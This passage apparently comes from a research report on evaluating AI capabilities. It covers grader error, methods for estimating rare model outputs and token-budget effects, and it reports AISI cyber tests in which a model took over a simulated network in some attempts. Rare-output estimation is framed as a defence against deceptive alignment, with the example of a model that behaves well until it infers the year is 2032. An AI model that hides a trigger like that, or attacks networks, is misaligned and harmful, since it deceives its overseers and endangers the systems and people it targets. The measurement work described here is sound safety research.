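The assumed shape of the distribution can also be wrong. When Feng and colleagues tested how well a beta distribution fitted their data, it passed in nine of the 12 set-ups, failed in two and was marginal in one. Kazdan and colleagues note that more attempts don't fix this problem. Even with unlimited attempts, the forecast settles on the value for the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true value.

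### Grader errors at low rates

All of these calculations treat the grader's verdict as the truth. If t and f are again the probabilities that it accepts a correct and a wrong output, the share of outputs that it accepts is

r = pt + (1 − p)f

If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, and the grader accepts 95% of correct outputs (t) and 1% of incorrect ones (f), the grader will accept 1.09% of all outputs, more than ten times the true rate. If the true rate were zero, it would accept 1.00%. In 10,000 outputs, the grader would accept about 109 in the first case and 100 in the second. Chance alone changes the second count by about 10 from one sample to the next, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model has the ability.

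If the grader's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f are known, the evaluator can calculate the true success rate p from the observed rate r as p = (r − f)/(t − f). But f must also be estimated from a limited sample. By the rule of three, a grader that makes no mistakes on 300 known failures may still have a false-positive rate as high as 1%, so 300 failures are too few for measuring a success rate of 0.1%.

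Repeated sampling makes grading errors a bigger problem. If a task is impossible and the grader wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, the evaluation has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A forecast fitted to such results would predict that the model will eventually solve every task, even if it can't, because the grader will eventually accept a failed attempt at each one.

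In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the choice of grader affected the results even at high rates. For the same three methods and two models, the two graders gave values of S_1000 that differed by 4.1 percentage points on average and by 9.6 points in one case (97.6% against 88.0%). The average difference between the graders was more than twice the average error of the forecasts.

When successes are rare, the grader often accepts so few outputs that people can check them all. In the example with 10,000 outputs, this means reading about 109. This check removes the false positives but doesn't find the successes that the grader rejected. If the grader recognises only half of the real successes, a run of n recorded failures supports an upper limit on the success rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n. The evaluator can find out how many successes the grader misses only by testing it on outputs known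 to be correct.

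## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

An evaluator would need ten billion trials to see a one-in-a-billion output about ten times. Low probability estimation tries to measure such rates with far fewer trials by using more information from each one than whether the output appeared. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem as estimating how often a trained model's output has some yes-or-no property, given an exact procedure for generating the model's inputs. In the paper's experiments, the property is that the model's most probable next token is a particular one, such as "tree". Decoding is greedy, so only the choice of input is random. Each target token is the most probable one for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs.

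Rates this low matter mainly because they can rise when the inputs change. In a recorded talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers who change the dates on old newspaper articles may leave inconsistencies that reveal the test. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the articles is convincing. They would then estimate how often the model would misbehave across all the articles. A good enough estimate could reveal the trigger even if the testers never generated a convincing article. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the paper, describes the technique in a post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only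 while that serves some hidden aim.

An estimate covers only the inputs that the recipe can generate. If none of the randomised articles would convince the model, the correct estimate is zero, which would wrongly reassure the testers.

### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the original recipe and Q(x) its probability under the new one. From n inputs drawn from Q, the estimate is

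p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [P(x_i) / Q(x_i)] × 1(x_i produces the target)

Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, and each has a probability of one in 10,000. The true rate is then one in 100 million. If Q raises each probability to 10% and leaves the other positions alone, 1,000 inputs will include about ten that produce "tree". Each of those ten has a weight of (0.0001/0.1)², or one millionth, so the estimate is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸, which matches the true rate.

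It is hard to find a good Q without already knowing which inputs work. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the target token's score. Their simpler method raises the probability of promising tokens at each position separately, so it cannot favour two tokens that work only as a pair. Their other method starts from a random input and repeatedly swaps tokens, favouring swaps that seem likely to raise the target's score. It can find combinations, but it takes more computation.

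Both methods are unbiased in principle, which only means their estimates are right on average over many runs. A method that returned 1,000 times the true rate in one run out of 1,000, and zero in the rest, would also be unbiased.

### Recombining the model's activations

Some triggers are impractical to find by searching over inputs. Hilton gives the example of a hash function, which scrambles its input quickly but in a way nobody knows how to reverse. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 32 binary zeros, guessing is the fastest known way to find such an input. But someone who recognised the hash function inside the model could work out that the rate of misbehaviour is about 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion, without finding an example.

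This is the argument for methods that look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. A simple version fits a bell curve to activations from ordinary inputs and calculates how much of the curve lies in the region where the target token wins. Hilton explained that the bell curve described typical activations well but not the extreme ones, which are the ones that matter for rare outputs. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) avoids fitting a curve. It has five steps:

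1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the last step, which turns them into a raw score, or logit, for each token.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Choose a direction that matters for the target token.
4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along this direction and a part b that is perpendicular to it.
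5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With 100,000 inputs there are ten billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero rate the method can report is one in ten billion. Checking all the combinations is fast because, for each b, the target wins over a single range of values of a, and sorting the values of a makes it easy to count how many fall in that range.

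The gain depends on both parts contributing to the rarity. If the target requires an a and a b that each occur once in 10,000 inputs, the true rate is one in 100 million if the two are independent. A sample of 100,000 inputs contains about ten of each, which makes about 100 successful combinations. If the target requires an a that occurs once in 100 million inputs but works with any b, the sample almost certainly contains no such a, and recombining doesn't help.

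QLD also treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If the unusual a and the unusual b never occurred in the same input, the true rate would be zero, but QLD would still estimate it at one in 100 million.

### The 2024 comparison and its zeros

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers (the usual design for language models) with only one, two or four layers. They used eight input distributions, in which each token is drawn independently. They ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, through each model for each distribution to establish the true rates. The estimation methods were limited to roughly 100,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

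Importance sampling outperformed QLD, and both outperformed direct sampling. In the discussion thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who shares the research agenda behind the paper calls this a negative result for that agenda, because QLD, the method it inspired, did worse than the importance sampling baseline. The commenter adds that first experiments are not conclusive.

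The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero. Their measure of error is infinite for a zero, so they first replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b, which turns a zero into b. They chose a, b and c using the true rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator in practice would not have true rates, since the method is supposed to estimate them.

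Without that correction, importance sampling often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it has not found any input that produces them. The search is hard in text because an input can change only by whole tokens, while a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. An evaluator who gets a zero cannot tell whether the output is impossible or the search failed.

### One in a billion as nine steps of one tenth

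Parulekar and Liu's own method adapts a technique called adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If reaching the target means passing nine levels, and the chance of passing each level after reaching it is one tenth, the overall probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Evaluators can measure each of these one-tenth chances with a modest sample.

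The method works on the same late activations as QLD. It scores each one by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. Starting with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, it repeats the following steps:

1. Set a threshold that about 40% of the activations pass, and record the exact share.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
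3. Move each copy by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold, so that the copies become different from one another.

When the threshold reaches zero, the estimate is the product of all the recorded shares. If the share is 40% at each level, estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. If the copies at each level were fully independent, the relative error would be about 13%, and direct sampling would need nearly 60 billion inputs to be as accurate.

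In practice the errors are much larger, because the random steps need a formula for how likely each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does, but they still treat the whitened coordinates as independent. They compared their default formula with a bell curve for 12 target tokens on the hardest of the eight input distributions. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the default formula, compared with 11 with the bell curve. The random steps can also lead to activations that no actual text would produce.

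Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal these errors, so an evaluator who gets nearly the same answer five times could still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. In five runs for each token, the estimates typically varied by no more than a factor of about 1.3, while the errors for different tokens varied by factors of about 5 to 1,300.

### What an overestimate and an underestimate cost

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu designed a measure of error, or loss, that stays finite. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

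loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A γ above zero gives extra weight to the rarest events. The most important setting is α, which determines how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. With γ = 0 and a negligible ε, the loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true rate:

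| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

At α = 2 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. An estimate 1,000 times too high then has a loss of about 6, and one 1,000 times too low has a loss of about 992.

Parulekar and Liu applied the loss to 256 target tokens for each distribution and model. They also fixed an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions with γ = 0, where lower is better.

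| Model and α | Importance sampling, token by token | Importance sampling, whole inputs | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

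When the scoring penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting does best, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. When it penalises underestimates more (α = 2), QLD does best on every model, because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this scoring penalises overestimates lightly. Splitting's estimates are closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low.

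Both methods now do better than importance sampling, although QLD ranked below it in 2024. The size of importance sampling's losses means little, however, because it depends heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero.

The advantage of splitting at α = 1.5 comes mainly from the rarest tokens. On the two- and four-layer models, QLD did better for tokens with rates above about one in two million. The true rates are least certain where splitting does best, since 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, which gives a relative error of 48%. But splitting also did best for tokens seen 50 to 199 times, where this error is at most 14%. Splitting used much more computation, taking nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for importance sampling.

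### Choosing an estimator for a safety audit

An auditor who overestimates a catastrophic failure rate may delay a safe model or pay for unnecessary safeguards, while one who underestimates it may approve a dangerous model. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest an α between 3 and 6, with a γ of 1 or 2, for audits of catastrophic risk, and an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods.

The choice of loss function affects what an auditor should report as well as which method to use. If the true rate is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 100,000, the estimate with the lowest expected loss (with γ = 0) is one in ten million at α = 1.5, about one in 200,000 at α = 2, and almost one in 100,000 at α = 3. The more heavily the loss function penalizes underestimates, the closer the best estimate is to the highest plausible rate.

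QLD's tendency to overestimate is a weak basis for such caution, because it is a side effect of treating dependent quantities as independent, and the same assumption could lower estimates in another model. QLD already underestimates sometimes. At α = 2, even an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss of only about 20, so QLD's average losses of 857 and 2,017 must come from severe underestimates. None of these methods provides the upper limit needed for a rule-out claim, and Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

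### From single tokens to whole answers

These experiments are much simpler than tests of dangerous capabilities. They estimate the probability of a single output token, while a working exploit may take thousands. The inputs are strings of independent tokens rather than natural text, and the largest model has four layers. All the methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Hilton's group has since moved to theory about even simpler networks. It conjectures that a calculation based on a network's structure can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

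Wu and Hilton's work also differs from most capability tests in the source of the rarity. They estimate how rare dangerous inputs are, as do Jones and colleagues in their forecasts from the highest observed probabilities, whereas most capability tests give a model the same task repeatedly and measure how often it succeeds.

Importance sampling also works for this second kind of rarity. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and sample complete answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, this matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates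 of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples drawn directly from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer.

The same researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B to show that harmful answers are often rare but possible. The model complied with 1.6% of them under greedy decoding and with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. An automatic judge decided whether the model had complied, so grading errors may account for some of the rarest apparent cases of compliance.

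This method is easier to apply to a model's willingness than to its ability. Evaluators can make a model less likely to refuse, and the harmful answers it then gives are often ones the original could also have given. For a task the model rarely completes, they would need a version that succeeds more often using solutions the original could also produce. A stronger model's solutions might have almost no probability under the original, and the estimate could then be close to zero even if the original could solve the task another way.

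Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model and copying promising answers while they are still incomplete. If there are 100 partial answers, each starts with a weight of 0.01. At set points, the method uses the model's internal activations to group answers that seem about equally likely to reach the rare outcome. If two of the 100 look more likely to reach it, the method might replace them with 50 copies weighing 0.0004 each and reduce the other 98 to 50 weighing 0.0196 each. The total weight of each group stays the same, and the final estimate is the sum of the weights of the answers that show the behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

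Splitting might suit long agent tasks, because many have a natural measure of progress. If a model got through each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones half the time, it would complete all 32 in about one attempt in four billion. If evaluators could save and copy the state of the simulated network, they might instead run 1,000 continuations at each step, starting from states that earlier continuations had reached, and multiply the 32 success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. This would take as many steps as 1,000 complete attempts, which could still use 100 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt. Parulekar and Liu leave multi-step failures to future work.

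## Measuring the gap by giving the same model more compute

Evaluators don't yet have an efficient way to estimate the chance of a rare success on long agent tasks, but they can measure an elicitation gap by running the same model under two set-ups. In recent studies, the better-equipped set-up mostly gives the model more inference compute, the computing power it uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually count this in tokens.

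### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds and methods for choosing among several answers. The papers that introduced these techniques used different benchmarks, and five points on one benchmark may be worth more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps:

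1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem and submitted the one a trained verifier rated highest. It outscored a 175-billion-parameter version that gave one answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, although some techniques needed about 100 times as much compute per answer.

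A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training does little for the benchmark. If ten times the training compute adds only one point, a technique that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on the MATH benchmark, and they concede that some of their figures look implausibly high. They took all their data from other papers and place little confidence in any single estimate. The measure also does not work when a task needs a tool, because no amount of training would let a model browse the web without a browser.

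Their advice to evaluators doesn't depend on the exact figures. Like METR, they recommend a safety margin, which a developer could create by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time.

### The same attempts at two budgets

McFadyen and colleagues report the difference in score directly instead of converting it into training compute. In their main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), HealthBench (medical conversations), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems). They added existing AISI data from The Last Ones and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which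 a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This brought the study to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven.

All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, with three forms of extra help:

- **Larger token budgets.** Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiment, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.
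- **Context compaction.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of its earlier work and continued from that.
- **Resubmission.** A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each one, a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach. If a second model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing, the attempt ended.

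In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there the scaffold reported the points scored instead.) In the other five, the scaffold reported only that the answer had been saved.

An attempt counts as successful once the model gives a correct answer, even if it later changes to a wrong one. The score therefore cannot fall as the budget grows, and the researchers can find the score at a smaller budget by cutting off the same attempts earlier. The table compares the upper end of the budgets in published evaluations with the budget in this study. The average gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale, and the figures after ± show their spread. The last column divides each gain by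 the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Published budget | Tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
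| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains have a spread almost as large as the gains themselves, so an average of 12 points is a poor prediction for any one model. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks in this study, so its gain equals 1.4 tasks.

Scores on TerminalBench rose little, mainly because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the published one. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose nearly as much as scores on FrontierMath. Scores on HealthBench rose almost not at all with a budget 625 times the published one.

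A blog post about the same work, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. Much of the difference between the post's and the paper's software figures comes from their starting points. The post measures gains from 1 million tokens, while the paper measures them from 7.3 million and 16 million, so the paper's figures leave out the earlier gains.

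The starting point can't explain the figure for Humanity's Last Exam. The post covers 1 to 5 million tokens on that benchmark, within the paper's range of 64,000 to 5 million, and a score that never falls can't gain more points over the shorter range. The post's percentages are therefore probably relative increases. On FrontierMath, the average score at 10 million tokens was 62.5%, so a gain of 11.7 points means it rose from 50.8%, a relative increase of 23%.

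### Rising curves and flat ones

If the score is still rising when an evaluation reaches its token cap, some of the attempts it records as failures would have succeeded with more tokens, so the reported score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as still rising if a tenfold increase in the token budget would add at least one percentage point at the rate of improvement seen over the last doubling. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models with capture-the-flag data at 50 million.

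On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings. At the same rate, another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would bring the model to about 35%. The gains must shrink at some point before the success rate reaches 100%, but results up to 50 million tokens can't show where.

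A flat curve is better evidence that a model has reached its limit, but only for the set-up tested. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

The rule for ending an attempt can also flatten a curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended this way. Raising the token cap would have barely helped these attempts, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe weak gains as a property of their protocol that may not hold for other scaffolds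 or tools.

### Telling the model when it is wrong

Letting a model resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. About 24% of first answers were correct in both conditions.

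Both conditions give credit for any correct answer, so the difference must come from how the models searched. Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it a reason to look for another one, while a model without feedback may keep submitting the same wrong answer. On this benchmark, successful attempts took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it. This suggests that feedback kept the models searching for longer and didn't just lead them to the answer sooner.

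On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

Someone who asks a model an expert-level question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model that its first 12 attempts were wrong. McFadyen and colleagues answer this objection by saying that correctness feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. This is a good defence of feedback in a hacking test, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. It doesn't justify feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback made the most difference. The 9.3-point gain is more relevant for users who can't check answers.

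Even 9.3 points overstates what that user would gain, because it counts correct answers that the model gave and then abandoned. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the attempts without feedback on the first or last answer alone, which they consider closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it. This must refer to scoring the last answer, because resubmission without feedback raised the solve rate 12.7 points above that of the first answer.

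Choosing among the submitted answers may recover some of the lost performance. In a small pilot, a language model that did this recovered much of it on some benchmarks. An evaluator could report three scores from the same attempts: how often any answer is correct, how often the last answer is correct, and how often the answer picked by an automatic selector is correct.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

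Someone with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt (serial scaling) or divide them among ten separate attempts of 1 million each (parallel scaling). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using pass@k, which counts ten attempts as a success if any one of them contains a correct answer. The table shows the results at each benchmark's full budget and the total budget at which ten short attempts begin to outperform one long one.

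| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten become better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Questions that a model can answer from its own knowledge take few tokens, so even a small budget covers ten full attempts. The other three benchmarks involve long work with tools, and splitting the budget into too many attempts leaves each one with too few tokens to finish. The Last Ones is an extreme case. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million each would have produced no complete run.

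Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So an evaluator who only draws more samples at the old token limit may miss much of what a newer model can do.

The large gain on HealthBench is doubtful because the grading was noisy. A language model scored each answer between 0 and 1, and for this comparison an attempt passed if its best answer reached 0.38. When the researchers checked this grader against two stronger ones, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. They argue that these errors cancel out on average, but pass@k depends on the best result, so more attempts make it more likely that an inflated score will reach 0.38.

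Suppose every answer to a question deserves a score of 0.2, and the grader's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A single answer would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass about 92% of the time. The real errors were partly shared between answers to the same question, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the 28-point gain may still be grading noise.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy. When the researchers checked its grader in the same way, they found that the grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, a set of ten wrong answers would include a false success about 0.5% of the time, which is far too rare to explain a 19-point gain.

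### New tasks, or the same tasks more often

A model's score can rise because it solves new tasks or because it more often solves tasks it could already solve sometimes. To separate these two effects, McFadyen and colleagues measured three quantities. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is the share of attempts on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. The table gives the estimated change between the oldest and newest models on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

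| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | — |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | — |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | — | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, but this is harder to interpret because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model solved, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

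Requiring two successes for reach excludes flukes, but also most rare abilities. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least twice in five attempts only 8% of the time. Some of the apparent growth in reach may therefore come from tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

### Late successes in cyber tests

The case for larger budgets in safety evaluations comes mostly from cyber tests. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, each tested models released up to the end of November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million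 tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero on those tasks, however many attempts it allowed.

These late successes were cheap. An average AISI run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. At $10 a run, a task that a model solves once in 20 attempts costs about $200 per success, an amount many attackers could afford.

Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose a budget. Evaluators divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at each of several token limits. Cost per success is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks and suggest choosing a budget near the lowest point.

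That is a sensible way to save money, but a rule-out claim may need a larger budget. An attacker who badly wants one particular result may keep paying after the average cost per success starts to rise, and the hardest tasks may need those extra tokens.

AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's ability. It also cites METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

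### A network takeover in three attempts out of ten

The Last Ones requires a model to combine, in one long attack, skills that the capture-the-flag tasks test separately. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the compute budget was multiplied by the same factor, and it did not level off within the range of budgets tested.

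Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones in AISI's tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version AISI received took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

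A rule that required success in most attempts would have recorded this as a failure, even though an attacker who can try again needs only one complete run. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed in at least three of five attempts only 16% of the time, and even the two-success rule for reach would count the task less than half the time. Readers also couldn't tell from an average of 22 steps that some attempts reached the end.

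Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The attempts on this network therefore don't establish that the newer version was better.

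The second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives stronger evidence of a difference. The first version never completed it, while the newer one did in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's. They have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. If defenders were present and half of all failed attempts led to discovery, an attacker with a 30% success rate per attempt would still have a 46% chance of succeeding before being caught. The success rate per attempt would probably be lower too. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that its tests do not show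 whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Why a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model's ability

Suppose a benchmark has 60 short tasks that take less than 1 million tokens and 40 long ones that take at least 5 million. An older model solves 40 of the short tasks and none of the long ones, whatever its budget. A newer model solves 50 short tasks and 30 long ones. With a cap of 1 million tokens, the older model scores 40 and the newer one scores 50. With a cap of 10 million, the older model still scores 40 but the newer one scores 80, so the smaller cap understates the newer model's ability by 30 points.

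AISI has evidence that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time skilled people needed with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The token count rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI's rules of thumb are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. With an exponent of at most 1.0, a task 60 times as long should take at most 60 times as many tokens, so the rules of thumb don't fit the exponent well, and the size of the relationship is less clear than its direction.

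McFadyen and colleagues' results partly support the argument. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the gain had little or no relationship with release date. A fixed token budget therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones on some benchmarks, but not all.

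The same effect can distort estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks models' time horizons, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on its cyber tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double it every two and a half months.

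The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In its earlier post on the speed of progress, AISI gave 12 hours as the length of its longest cyber task, so 14 hours is probably longer than any task in the test. AISI explained in the same post that it kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to make models comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons.

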